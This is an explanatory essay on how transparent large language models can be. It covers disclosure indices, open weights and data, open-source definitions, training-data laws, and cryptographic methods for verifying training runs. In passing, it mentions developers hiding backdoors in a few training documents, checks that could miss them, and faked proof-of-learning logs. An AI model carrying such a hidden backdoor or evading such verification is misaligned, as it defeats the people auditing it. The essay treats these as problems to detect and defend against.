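# Whether large language models and the applications built on them can be made transparent

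## What transparency means for a language model

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It computes how likely each possible next piece of text is, picks one, adds it to the text so far and repeats the process. Chatbots, coding assistants and many search tools work this way. Most run on a foundation model, a large model that a developer trains on a broad collection of data and other companies adapt to their own uses. A product built on a foundation model is called a downstream application.

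Transparency loosely means how much people can find out about a language model or an application built on one. *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* (2023) noted that the term has no agreed definition. It already had at least two meanings before chatbots became popular. *Modeling Disclosive Transparency in NLP Application Descriptions* (2021) separated transparency as disclosure, the information a producer gives to buyers, users and the public, from transparency as explainability. A company can do well on one and badly on the other.

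### From raw text to an application

Text enters a model as tokens, which are common words, fragments of rarer words, and punctuation marks. Each token has a number, so the model can process text by doing arithmetic. It does this in a neural network, which consists of layers of simple connected units. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, defines a weight as the strength of one connection. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) lists 117 million weights for OpenAI's GPT-1 of 2018 and a trillion for Kimi K2, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

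In pretraining, the developer starts with random weights and runs a vast body of text through the network. At each position, the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If it assigned probability *p* to the actual next token, the error is −log *p*, which is about 0.7 when *p* is one half and about 4.6 when *p* is one in a hundred. A training algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and the process repeats over trillions of tokens. (FineWeb, a public collection of filtered web text, holds up to 15 trillion.) Nobody writes rules for the model to follow, and the procedure doesn't normally record which document changed which weight, so the finished weights, as Hohensinner and colleagues point out, do not link back to the training data.

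A model that has only been pretrained can continue text but makes a poor assistant, and it may answer a question with five more questions. Developers address this in post-training, much of which is fine-tuning, meaning further training on a smaller set of data. According to *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026), post-training material usually includes instructions with good answers, examples of reasoning and safe behaviour, pairs of answers in which one is preferable, and tasks with a reward for success. Part of this material often comes from another language model, whose developer may have disclosed very little about it.

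Suppose an airline wants to use the model for a help desk. It can fine-tune the model again on its own transcripts, which changes the weights. It can also leave the weights alone and write a system prompt, a set of instructions that its software places before the customer's message and that the customer usually never sees. The software may also fetch the airline's refund policy and add it to the prompt. The system prompt, the policy, the conversation so far and the new question together form the input context, which is all the tokens the model processes for this answer. As these tokens pass through the layers, the network computes intermediate numbers called activations, which are specific to this input. Answering a question does not change the weights. Other software may rewrite questions before they reach the model or filter answers before they reach the customer. Hohensinner and colleagues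 treat these parts as a grey zone because only some systems have them.

### Three questions about one answer

Suppose a help desk that runs on a language model refuses a passenger's request for a refund. She might want to know what the developers made the model from, how the model arrived at this answer, or which model is running and under which instructions.

These questions need different kinds of evidence. The evidence of what the developers made the model from is in their data stores. How the model produced the refusal depends on its weights and on its activations during a second or two of computing. Which model and instructions are running depends on the server's current setup, which may be different tomorrow. Someone who had read every document in the training data still could not tell whether the refusal came from the model's general habits, the pasted policy or a line in the system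 prompt, and reading the system prompt would teach them nothing about the training data. Often the passenger cannot even name the model, because foundation models, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) observes, may power applications without users being aware of it.

### Disclosure, verifiability and intelligibility

Each of the three questions can also have a better or worse kind of answer.

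Disclosure means that a developer publishes information. In 2024 the Israeli company AI21 Labs stated that it had used a corpus of 1.2 trillion tokens. This disclosure is useful, but a reader without the corpus cannot count the tokens to check the figure.

Verifiability is whether an outsider can check that a disclosure is true. When a developer publishes a model's weights, it can also publish a hash, a short string computed from the file that, for practical purposes, always changes if even one weight does. Anyone who downloads the file can recompute the hash to confirm that the copy is intact. This check is very reliable but narrow. It does not establish which data produced the weights, or help the downloader interpret the billions of numbers in the file. *OPEN-1B* (2026) holds that even a model released with its data and recipe is not fully verifiable unless the training used reproducible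 operations.

Information about a model is intelligible if a person who has it can understand from it why the model behaves as it does. Anybody can understand a system prompt reading "send all refund requests to the web form and do not discuss exceptions", and it would largely explain the passenger's refusal. But if the airline posted that text on its website, she couldn't check that it was the text in use. The public token count can't be checked either, while the downloaded weights can be checked but are unreadable.

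*AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* distinguishes a functional understanding of what a system can do and what its limits are from a mechanistic understanding of how its parts produce the result. Most drivers have only a functional understanding of their cars and manage well. But functional understanding is less useful for explaining why a model gave one answer rather than another.

An answer to that question is an explanation, and an explanation can be plausible without being faithful. It is plausible if a sensible reader would accept it, and faithful if it reflects what actually produced the output. Suppose a bank's assistant recommends refusing a loan and gives the applicant's low income as the reason. If raising the income alone doesn't change the recommendation but changing the postcode does, the explanation is plausible but not faithful. The way to test faithfulness is to change the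 input or the activations and see whether the output changes as it should if the explanation is right. An explanation can also be perfectly faithful but teach the reader nothing, as with a printout of every multiplication behind the loan decision.

A language model's explanation of its own answer can be especially misleading, because models are trained to produce fluent, reasonable-sounding text whether or not it describes their own computation. A citation can mislead in the same way if it supports a sentence that the model would have written without it. Expertise doesn't protect people much. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which the charts in popular tools for explaining models often led data scientists to trust the tools too much and misuse them.

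### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Disclosure is the easiest part of transparency to measure, and researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton have measured it since 2023. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) scored each developer on its flagship model, using 100 yes-or-no indicators worth one point each. Upstream indicators cover what goes into a model, such as data, human labour and computing power. Model indicators cover its size, capabilities and risks, and downstream indicators cover distribution, usage rules and effects on society.

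| Edition | Developers | Source of the information | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | The research team's search of public material | Original 100 | 37 |
| 2024 | 14 | Reports by the developers | The same 100 | 58 |
| 2025 | 13 | Seven reports by developers, six by the research team | 55 new, 36 adapted, 9 unchanged | 40.69 |

The apparent rise in developers' transparency in 2024 and the apparent fall in 2025, both shown in the last column, are somewhat misleading.

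*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) kept the 2023 indicators but changed how answers were collected. Developers could now include information in their reports that they had never made public, and they did so on 16.6 indicators on average. The eight developers in both editions gained 19 points on average. The gain is real, since the information is now public, though developers disclosed much of it because they were asked.

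The 17-point fall in the average score in 2025 is harder to interpret. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) deliberately made its criteria stricter. A developer could once earn a point by describing a language model as capable of "text generation", but now has to list the capabilities it specifically optimised for in post-training. Four companies were new, and all scored below the average. Where a company declined to write a report, the researchers wrote one from public sources, and those reports scored about half as well as the companies' own. Comparing only the nine companies in both editions avoids some of these problems. Seven of them scored lower, IBM and Writer scored higher, and the average fell by about 6 points, though this figure still mixes old indicators with new ones.

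Some of the decline in disclosure is certainly real, because companies withheld specific information they had previously disclosed. AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data in 2024 but not in 2025. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its provider of computing power in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to the project's own web page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

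The topics with the lowest scores have changed less than the averages. In 2023 the worst scores were for impact on society (11%), labour and computing power (17% each) and data (20%). In 2025, with most of the indicators rewritten, the lowest scores were for the properties of training data (15%), usage data (25%), computing power (26%) and impact (29%). Eight of the 13 companies scored zero on training data properties, which include the data's size, its mix of languages and subjects, and whether outsiders can access it. No company adequately disclosed how much its test questions overlap with its training data, which makes it hard to know how far to trust the published test results.

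Two researchers independently compare a company's disclosures with each criterion in the Index, and in 2025 they agreed in 89.4% of cases. A point is therefore good evidence that the company disclosed the information, but no evidence that the information is true. A few indicators, such as open weights or a change log, require the company to release something that anyone can inspect, but for most of the others a false figure could earn the same point as a true one. The Index also does not measure how well anyone understands a model. IBM's score of 95 in 2025, the highest so far, does not mean that anyone can explain why its Granite model gives a particular answer. The closest indicator covers whether users can see the intermediate text a model writes before it replies. To satisfy the indicator on the instructions in force, a developer need only publish its default system prompt for one distribution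 channel, and the Index does not cover the airline's prompt at all.

### How much more disclosure is possible, and for whom

Bommasani and colleagues concluded in 2024 that "greater transparency is feasible", mainly on the evidence that 96 of the 100 indicators had each already been met by at least one developer. Wan and colleagues add that on most topics some companies score near zero and others near the top, so companies' own choices must explain much of the difference.

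Anthropic justified withholding information on 27 indicators by saying it was proprietary. Google argued that exact figures for computing power, combined with a model's size and architecture, would help competitors reconstruct its methods, and that details of training data could help people who want to poison it. The risk of lawsuits also deters disclosure, since publishing a dataset lets anyone search it for copyrighted or personal material, as Zingg and colleagues note. Appeals to security look weaker than the other reasons, because both Anthropic and Google described their protections against theft of model weights fully enough to earn the point for that indicator.

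IBM's example shows that a firm can disclose nearly everything on the Index's list and stay in business, but not that a leading developer could do so without much commercial harm. IBM sells to companies that want assurances before they build on a model. It put the whole cost of its Granite 3 8B model at about $10 million, while a leading system costs hundreds of millions to develop from scratch. The developers whose models probably used the most computing power are also the most secretive about how much they used. Legal requirements may increase disclosure. Wan and colleagues expected scores on training data to rise because the European Union's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data.

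More disclosure would still help only those who can use it. In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) argue that investors, governments, campaigners and researchers need different information because they make different decisions. (Wallace works for Partnership on AI, a non-profit that publishes disclosure recommendations, and Allison-Hope consults for it.) A survey by Smith and colleagues of 250 ordinary users, 94 people who build AI products and 56 who work on policy supports a similar claim. Among the builders, 53% said current practice reflected their needs "very well", compared with 49% of the policy people and 28% of the users. While 73% of builders knew of system cards, the documents in which developers describe a system and its risks, only 29% of users did.

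The survey used a convenience sample, and many of the policy respondents came through the researchers' own contacts. It also recorded whether people believed a feature was available, which depends partly on whether they knew where to look. The contrast is large enough that I guess its direction would hold despite these limitations, but not its exact size.

Needs also shift with the task. In the survey, the share of users who wanted a statement of what the system should not be used for rose from 12% for a low-stakes question to 44% when the same users considered one about health. The largest unmet needs in all three groups included information about training data, an indication of how certain an answer is, and the system prompt.

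## What open weights, open data and open code reveal

The Transparency Index mostly scores what developers say about their models. A developer can go further by releasing the weights, the training data or the pipeline for anyone to examine. The training data is the text used at every stage from pretraining to the last round of fine-tuning. The pipeline is the code that filtered the data and trained the model, along with its settings and documentation.

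Developers release different combinations of weights, data and code. The grades and examples below follow Zingg and colleagues, who sorted models by what was public in October 2026.

| What the developer releases | Examples | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (fully closed) | OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini | Send inputs and read outputs |
| Weights only | Llama 4 (Meta), Qwen 3 (Alibaba), DeepSeek V4, Mistral Large 3 | Also run an unchanging copy, check its hash, read its activations and fine-tune it |
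| Weights and pipeline | ALIA (Spain) | Also inspect the data filters and training settings |
| Weights and data | Zamba2 (Zyphra) | Also search the training text (but not inspect the filters) |
| Weights, data and pipeline (fully open) | OLMo (Ai2), Pythia (EleutherAI), Apertus 1.5 (Switzerland), Marin (Stanford and the Marin community) | All of the above, and often study the model at earlier stages of training |

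The term "fully open" is slightly generous here, because a developer qualifies by publishing most of the training data. Hugging Face withholds a small fraction of SmolLM3's data, and NVIDIA withholds some of Nemotron 3's data that it has no right to redistribute. Zingg and colleagues found no notable model with public data or code but secret weights.

### What each release adds

With a fully closed model, an outsider can only ask questions and study the replies. The developer may also replace the model at any time, so test results from March may not apply to the model in use in April.

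Downloading the weights solves this problem. The file stays the same, users can check its hash to confirm that it is the one the developer published, and the results of testing a copy apply when that copy is used. The developer also cannot withdraw it. An airline that runs its help desk on a downloaded model knows exactly which model it has, though its passengers have to trust what the airline tells them. Researchers can record the activations behind a particular answer, or alter the weights and see what changes. But they can learn very little from the weights about where the model came from.

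The pipeline shows what the developer set out to do. Suppose a filter discards every web page that contains a word from a list of obscenities. A reader of the code can guess that the filter will also discard some pages of medical advice, but can't find out how many it removed or what got through without the data.

Open data lets people check more directly what a model was trained on. A novelist can search it for her novel, and a researcher can search it for the questions in a published test. If the questions are there, the model's high score on that test may reflect memory more than ability.

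When the data and the pipeline are both public, researchers can experiment on the training process. Some developers also publish checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved partway through training. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) describes a study in which researchers added new information to OLMo's training data and observed how the model memorised or forgot it. With only the final weights, they would have had no earlier checkpoints to compare and no original data to mix the new information into.

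Others can also build on a fully open model. In *Instella*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) at the chip maker AMD describe a model with 3 billion weights that builds on OLMo. They adapted OLMo's training code, took the first 4.07 trillion tokens of training text from a published OLMo data mix, and reused OLMo's data on which of two answers is preferred. They argue that weights alone do not let researchers reproduce a model's results, check whether test questions leaked into its training data, or study how the choice of data affects it. They also report that Instella beats earlier fully open models of its size and competes with open-weight ones. This is some evidence that a model can be fully open without losing much quality, but only for models far smaller than the leading ones.

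The Open Source Initiative argues, on grounds of trust, that a model's weights give some insight into why it produced an output, but that no one can fully inspect the model without the code and the data, or at least detailed information about the data. It is right that weights are not enough, but adding the code and data is a less complete remedy than its argument suggests, because a researcher can have all of OLMo's weights, code and data and still be unable to explain one of its answers.

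### Why open models are harder to check than open-source software

Much of the enthusiasm for open models comes from experience with open-source software. Programmers write source code that other programmers can read, and a compiler turns it into a program a computer can run. If the code is public and enough people read it, the argument goes, somebody will notice each mistake.

If the airline's refund rule were written as an ordinary program, a line of code would refuse claims made more than 30 days after the flight. A reviewer could find the line, see that it causes the refusal and change the 30 to 60. If a language model had learned the same rule in training, the reviewer would find only weights, which Zingg and colleagues point out have no clear semantic link to the model's behaviour. People can read the training data, but there is far too much of it to inspect closely, even with automated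 tools. Reviewers can build a detector for a particular kind of flaw only if they know what to look for, and a malicious developer can hide a backdoor in a few documents. There is also no practical way yet to confirm that a leading model's published weights came from the published data and code.

Flaws are also harder to repair in a model than in ordinary software, where a developer can typically change a few lines and send out an update. Suppose a reviewer finds that an open model gives dangerous advice when a question is worded a certain way. The model's developer can fine-tune it on better answers or try "unlearning", which is training meant to remove something the model has learned. Zingg and colleagues report that both methods are unreliable and sometimes only hide the flaw better. To be certain that the flaw is gone, the developer has to retrain the model from scratch, which is too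 expensive to do for every discovery. Even a good repair may not reach the people who need it, because many copies run offline and some users have changed theirs so much that the update no longer fits.

People who install a security update for ordinary software usually protect themselves, but updating an open model often doesn't protect the people at risk. If someone can trick the model into explaining how to make a weapon, the likely victims are people who have never used it, and the attacker has no reason to install the update.

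This comparison can make software look better than it is. Serious mistakes have gone unnoticed in public source code for years, and Zingg and colleagues cite a study that found no significant difference in the number or severity of vulnerabilities between open and closed software. An open model also includes ordinary software. Some models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share them, have come with malicious loading scripts, which reviewers can catch by reading the code. The usual benefits of open source therefore apply to the pipeline. Open weights are useful mainly because people can experiment on them.

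### What counts as open source AI

Many companies call a model "open source" when they have published only its weights. In October 2024, the Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, tried to settle what the term means for AI by publishing its Open Source AI Definition. The definition requires that people be free to use, study, modify and share the system, and that the developer release the weights and the complete code for training and running it.

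For an AI system to count as open source, the Open Source Initiative asks for "data information" rather than the release of all the training data. This information must be detailed enough that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system". It includes a description of all the data, even the parts that cannot be shared, and lists of where to get any data that is publicly available or for sale.

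Some advocates of free software thought the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI was far too weak. Kühn (2024), in *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of “Open Source”*, objected on behalf of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit that defends users' rights over software. He argued that the definition requires too little disclosure of training sets for the public to reproduce these systems. He attributed this to the Initiative's view that a definition no existing system could meet would be pointless. He wanted the Initiative to publish recommendations for the time being, because he thought a good answer could take a decade.

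The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* defends the compromise. It argues that training data is not source code, because nobody programs a model by writing its training data. It adds that volunteers who analysed existing systems thought the code for training and data processing mattered more to people who want to modify a model. A rule that all data must be public would also confine open source AI to subjects where the data is free to share, which would largely exclude medicine. But with a detailed description of the training data, a hospital could assemble records of the same structure from its own patients and train its own version.

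The answers also say that developers must share any data they can legally share, although the definition itself mentions only descriptions and lists. According to a statement quoted by the news site FOSS Force, the Free Software Foundation would call an application with private training data "nonfree", but thinks using one could be "ethically excusable" for a task such as diagnosing disease.

The Initiative's argument is fairly convincing if the aim is to let others build a similar model, but weaker if the aim is to find out what shaped the original. A description of the training data doesn't let anyone check whether the data contains a particular name or test question, or confirm that the developer left nothing out.

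Separate labels can accommodate both aims. In May 2026 the digital ministers of the G7, a group of large democracies, approved four non-binding labels. "Open Source AI with Open Data" includes the full training data. "Open Source AI" may omit data, but only where sharing it is "legally or technically impossible". "Open Weights AI" and "Weights Available AI" differ only in their licences. Under the second label, a developer may restrict who uses the model and for what. The Open Source Initiative (2026), which helped to draft the G7 document, acknowledged that its exceptions for data are narrower than the Initiative's own.

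The Open Source Initiative's definition is still disputed. According to OpenUK's *AI Openness Report July 2026* (2026), the definition did not gain support, and rating each component separately is probably a better approach. Mozilla's *A New Approach to Open Source AI* (August 2026) likewise treats openness as a matter of degree and doesn't prescribe one correct level. The Initiative's *Open Source AI Salons* (2026) had begun to discuss the definition's future by November 2026.

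Prominent developers rarely meet even the weaker requirement. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe the Initiative asks for. The standard is a little unclear, because Mozilla lists the ten points of the Initiative's older software definition beside this result, and none of them is about training data. But Pythia, OLMo and three other models passed when volunteers tested the Initiative's definition, while Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed. In its introduction, Mozilla also praises a Swiss consortium for publishing its weights, data and training code.

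Mozilla reports that in August 2026, eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, had open weights. Demand for these models has evidently not forced developers to publish the training data.

### Why developers keep data back

Publishing training data can give plaintiffs evidence against the developer. If a novelist finds her book in a public dataset, the developer can hardly dispute it, whereas with a closed model her only evidence is the model's behaviour. Courts have not settled what developers owe her, and Zingg and colleagues report that this uncertainty has already led developers to publish less training data. Keeping the data secret gives developers only partial protection, because researchers have extracted training text from closed models using only prompts.

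Developers can sometimes lawfully train on a text but not redistribute it. For example, the European Union's exceptions for text and data mining permit AI training on copyrighted material but not its redistribution, according to an article on the open-source site All Things Open. A rule that required developers to publish all their training data could therefore force them to break the law. A work may also be in the public domain in one country but not in another, the Open Source Initiative notes, so a developer who is confident about using it at home may not be able to assure users elsewhere that they can use it too.

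Personal and proprietary data are also difficult to publish. Developers can run software that removes names, addresses and similar details before training, but it misses some of them and damages harmless text. Zingg and colleagues cite evidence that high-quality proprietary data improves models, but its owners are unlikely to let a developer publish it. Some otherwise open developers therefore publish most of their data and keep the rest private.

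Other developers publish a list of links instead of the text. This saves storage and avoids some legal trouble, but the lists become less usable over time. The books in RedPajama, an open dataset, are no longer available, and a collection of Finnish news changed its licence. Whoever controls a linked page can also change it, by accident or to plant harmful text. An outsider who follows the links two years later may assemble a rather different dataset from the one the developer used.

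Even complete data can have an obscure origin if another language model wrote part of it. Language models wrote much of Nemotron's post-training data on mathematics and coding. For Apertus, the Swiss developers used answers written by one model, and another model helped to score them against a document called the Swiss AI Charter. Instella's fully public data includes 28.5 million tokens of mathematics problems that Liu and colleagues produced with Qwen2.5-72B, a model from Alibaba. Qwen turned existing problems into small programs, and the researchers changed the numbers to generate new problems and answers. Anyone can read the results, but Alibaba has not disclosed what it trained Qwen on.

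Those problems make up only about 0.05% of the 58 billion tokens in Instella's second stage of pretraining, and the programs calculate the answers, so Qwen's influence is probably small. A model's influence may be greater when it writes or judges the examples of good behaviour. Research that Zingg and colleagues cite shows that a model can inherit traits from another model whose output it learns from. If that other model is closed, outsiders may be unable to find out where those traits came from.

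### What disclosure laws have produced

Most developers will not publish their data voluntarily, so some governments require them to describe it. The European Union's AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose AI models, including large foundation models. These providers must write a sufficiently detailed summary of their training content, document their models and adopt a copyright policy, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

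These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them for another year. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and order corrections. It can also restrict a model's access to the market and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The office made its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

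Outsiders can now start an investigation too. According to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a Chinese business report on the new powers, any person or company can file a complaint about a suspected violation. Companies that build on someone else's model have a separate channel. The airline could use it if it thought its supplier's technical documentation fell short of the Act. These complaints could bring much more information to the regulator than to the public, since documents that the AI Office demands do not automatically become public. The novelist still gets a summary, which she can't search for her book. Zingg and colleagues also note that the Act eases some obligations for models under open-source licences, which could leave those models with less scrutiny.

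California's Training Data Transparency Act, AB 2013, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their datasets under twelve headings (Orr 2026, *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*). The headings include the types of data, how the developer acquired and cleaned it, and whether it contains copyrighted, private or synthetic material.

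The early filings are vague. OpenAI's filing lists publicly available internet sources, datasets licensed from other companies, synthetic data, and data from users and human labellers. Most large chatbot developers could probably post a similar list. Copyright holders cannot tell from the filing whether their works are in the data, and it does not explicitly state whether the data includes private information. Orr compares such filings to "transparency theater", the legal scholar Evelyn Douek's phrase for compliance that is mostly for show.

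Elon Musk's company xAI nevertheless challenged the law in court. It argued that the law forces it to give up trade secrets, in violation of the Fifth Amendment, and compels it to speak, in violation of the First. A federal court in California ruled against xAI in March 2026, and the company is appealing. The strength of its argument about secrets depends on how much detail a "high-level" summary must contain. If a list like OpenAI's is enough, it is hard to see which secrets xAI would have to reveal. If the law requires much more, xAI has a better argument, but OpenAI's filing looks inadequate.

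Orr doubts that more detail would be enough, because the contents of a dataset do not reveal why a developer chose them. He gives the example of web crawlers, programs that follow links and collect pages. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all run their own, but outsiders do not know how these crawlers find new pages or which they collect first. Research on other crawlers suggests that such choices can favour older, well-linked, English-language pages from institutions. A list of the collected pages might show the imbalance, but not whether anyone intended it, noticed it or considered an alternative. Developers also tend to write their documentation afterwards, which makes a series of improvised decisions look like a neat plan.

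A novelist who wants to know whether her book is in the dataset would be helped by a better list of its contents, even if the developer didn't explain its choices. But speakers of a language that the data barely covers may want to argue that the developer should have chosen differently, and for that they need to know what the alternatives were. Fully open developers can provide some of this information. Their filtering code shows how they selected the data, and if they also publish their logs and test results, outsiders may be able to see which options they tried and rejected. A written statement of reasons would be much weaker evidence, because a company can write it after the fact, as it does the rest of its documentation.

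## Whether published weights can be tied to published training data

Suppose the novelist searches the published training data of a fully open model and does not find her book. This should reassure her only if the developer trained the model on that data and nothing else. If the developer used a larger dataset and published a cleaned-up version, she learns very little about the model from her search.

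Programmers solve a similar problem with reproducible builds, which turn the same source code into exactly the same program every time. Anyone can then rebuild the program and compare it, bit by bit, with the one the vendor distributes. The equivalent for a language model would be to run the published code on the published data and compare the resulting weights with the published ones. Zingg and colleagues explain that this is impractical because even a faithful rerun almost never gives the same weights, and very few organisations could afford one.

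### Why retraining gives different weights

Computers store most fractions approximately and round the result of nearly every operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different answer. In the common 64-bit format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, but 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6.

Training involves many long sums, which developers run on graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do thousands of calculations at once. A GPU splits a long sum into parts and combines the partial results in an order that depends on the hardware, while an ordinary processor may add the terms from first to last. According to *OPEN-1B*, chips also differ in how often they round when they multiply and then add, whether they treat extremely small numbers as zero, and which random numbers they generate from the same starting value, or seed.

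Each discrepancy is tiny, but they accumulate because each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced. Two runs carried out honestly end with different weights, so an outsider who finds a mismatch can't tell whether the developer cheated. Comparing the two models' behavior is a poor substitute. *OVIG* (2026) points out that a trainer could skip some of the work or make small, targeted changes without much effect on overall performance.

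Developers can make a training run repeatable on the same machines fairly cheaply. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) report that this adds 1.6–8.2% to the cost of training a Llama model with 7 billion weights on eight GPUs. An outsider who repeated the run on different chips would still get different weights, and one with the right chips would need a great many of them to repeat a large run. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was trained on 16,384 GPUs, and estimates of the cost of a run like that range from $60 million to $120 million.

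Researchers have therefore looked for ways to check a training run without repeating all of it. The main proposals are proof-of-learning, zero-knowledge proofs, verifiable training and attested training.

### Proof-of-learning

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed that the trainer keep a log of the training run. The log contains checkpoints of the weights at regular intervals, the training settings and a record of which data went into each step. A verifier picks some of the intervals, loads the checkpoint at the start of each one, repeats the training steps and compares the result with the next checkpoint in the log.

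Because of rounding, the verifier can't demand an exact match. Suppose she repeats *k* training steps from the logged weights and gets *W′*, while the logged result is *W*. She accepts the interval if the distance between *W′* and *W* is less than a threshold *δ*. She sets *δ* above the noise that hardware normally causes but well below the difference between two separate training runs.

Jia and colleagues mainly wanted to help a model's owner in a dispute with a thief, who would have the weights but no log. They argued that faking a log would take at least as much computing as training the model. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) reports that researchers have since found ways to fake one with less computing. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) traces part of the weakness to the tolerance for noise, and concludes that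 nobody can design a provably robust version without a better theory of how training works.

Even if the log looks honest, the method is a weak test of whether the developer used extra data. A check that allows for noise could miss the few undisclosed examples needed to plant a backdoor. No one has shown that the method is practical for large models either. Fang and colleagues' examples are image classifiers, one with about 270,000 weights. One copy of Llama 3.1 405B's weights takes up about 810 gigabytes, and the developer would have to store many copies.

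### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A trainer could use one to prove that certain weights came from a certain dataset while keeping both secret, so in principle the method would work for closed models too.

The trainer first publishes commitments, which are short fingerprints that fix the data and the starting weights without disclosing them. It then rewrites the training calculation as a very large set of equations and proves that it knows values that satisfy all of them. A technique called sumcheck illustrates how checking can take much less work than the calculation. Suppose the trainer claims that a sum of 2ⁿ terms has a certain total. The verifier asks the trainer *n* rounds of random questions, or 30 rounds for a billion terms, instead of adding up the terms. A trainer who lied about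 the total will almost certainly be caught in an inconsistency.

According to *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), the proof fails, except with negligible probability, if the trainer swaps in other examples, skips or reorders updates, or changes the settings. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a system called ZkAudit that lets auditors later request further calculations on the committed data and model. The novelist might one day use such a system to get a proven answer about a dataset she is not allowed to see.

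The obstacle is the amount of computation the trainer needs to produce a proof. A verifier can check a proof in seconds at most, but *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that for models with 3 to 13 billion weights, proving a single fine-tuning step takes two to four minutes on a data-centre GPU, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. One reason is that the proof must account for every intermediate value. For a model with 7 billion weights, one step allocates about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, which fits on a GPU only because the software handles one layer at a time. The proofs also use exact arithmetic on very large whole numbers, while AI chips are built for fast, approximate arithmetic on small ones.

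These figures are for low-rank fine-tuning, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. Pretraining changes every weight. Even at two minutes a step, proving a run of 81,000 steps would take almost four months on one GPU, and a pretraining step would take far longer than two minutes to prove. An earlier system, Kaizen, covered full training steps but needed about 15 minutes for each step of VGG-11, an image-recognition network.

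That figure comes from Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*. Their own system is much faster because it instead proves how well the finished model scores on test text. The trainer commits to the weights before an auditor chooses the text, then proves the score. For a model with 13 billion weights, proving the main operations takes 131 seconds, however long the training run was. Despite the phrase "proof of training" in the title, the proof does not establish which data the weights came from.

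Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think that proofs of full pretraining are feasible if the trainer proves only randomly chosen pieces of the run. The trainer would publish fingerprints of its data, initial weights and intermediate results during the run. The auditor's own device would record the traffic between the machines, so that the trainer couldn't invent a run. When challenged on a step, the trainer would rerun it and prove that the results match the fingerprints. They estimate that this would add about 2–10% to the trainer's costs, compared with an earlier estimate of a factor of about 500,000 for zero-knowledge methods. They have not built the system, expect a working version to take about 36 months, and list thirteen open problems. Their design does not yet cover reinforcement learning or the "mixture-of-experts" designs that many leading models use.

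### Verifiable training

Verifiable training removes the noise that different hardware introduces, rather than tolerating it. *Optimistic verifiable training by controlling hardware nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a method for clients such as an education start-up that pays a service to fine-tune a model and cannot see whether the service did it honestly. If two parties can get identical results on different hardware, an auditor can repeat the training and treat any difference as evidence of error or fraud.

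The largest complete demonstration is OPEN-1B, which the company Gensyn released in September 2026. The model has 1.61 billion weights, and Gensyn trained it on 400 billion tokens with 48 GPUs. The training software adds numbers in a fixed order, rounds the same way on every chip, and computes each random number from a published seed and a position. The seed also determines the order of the training documents, regardless of the number of GPUs.

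Gensyn published the data, the training code, a checkpoint every 100 steps and a hash for each of the 80,957 steps. An auditor can replay a step on a consumer GPU, an Apple computer or an ordinary processor. Her machine works through the calculations one at a time, where the 48 GPUs used in training ran them in parallel, and the resulting hash must match the published one.

A typical step took Gensyn's GPUs 28 seconds, so one GPU of the same kind would need roughly 22 minutes to replay it, and more than three and a half years to replay the whole run. Gensyn therefore wants many volunteers to certify a few steps each. The guarantee covers the whole run only if enough people take part.

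The exact arithmetic also made training about five times slower than with ordinary optimised software. Partly for this reason, Gensyn used a tenth as much text as Ai2 did for a similar model, OLMo 2 1B. OPEN-1B scored 50.1 on a set of ten standard tests, against 61.5 for OLMo. Gensyn's library for the arithmetic is proprietary, so auditors also depend on Gensyn's software to check its work.

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) avoid most of this expense by replaying steps on the trainer's own machines. Their software records fingerprints of the data and weights at every update, links the records so that nobody can alter an old one undetected, and recalculates about 1% of the updates during the run. A verifier can check the resulting certificate on a single processor core and can ask whether a particular text was in the training data. For a model with 2.02 billion weights, the system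 added at most 19% to training time and 11% to memory use.

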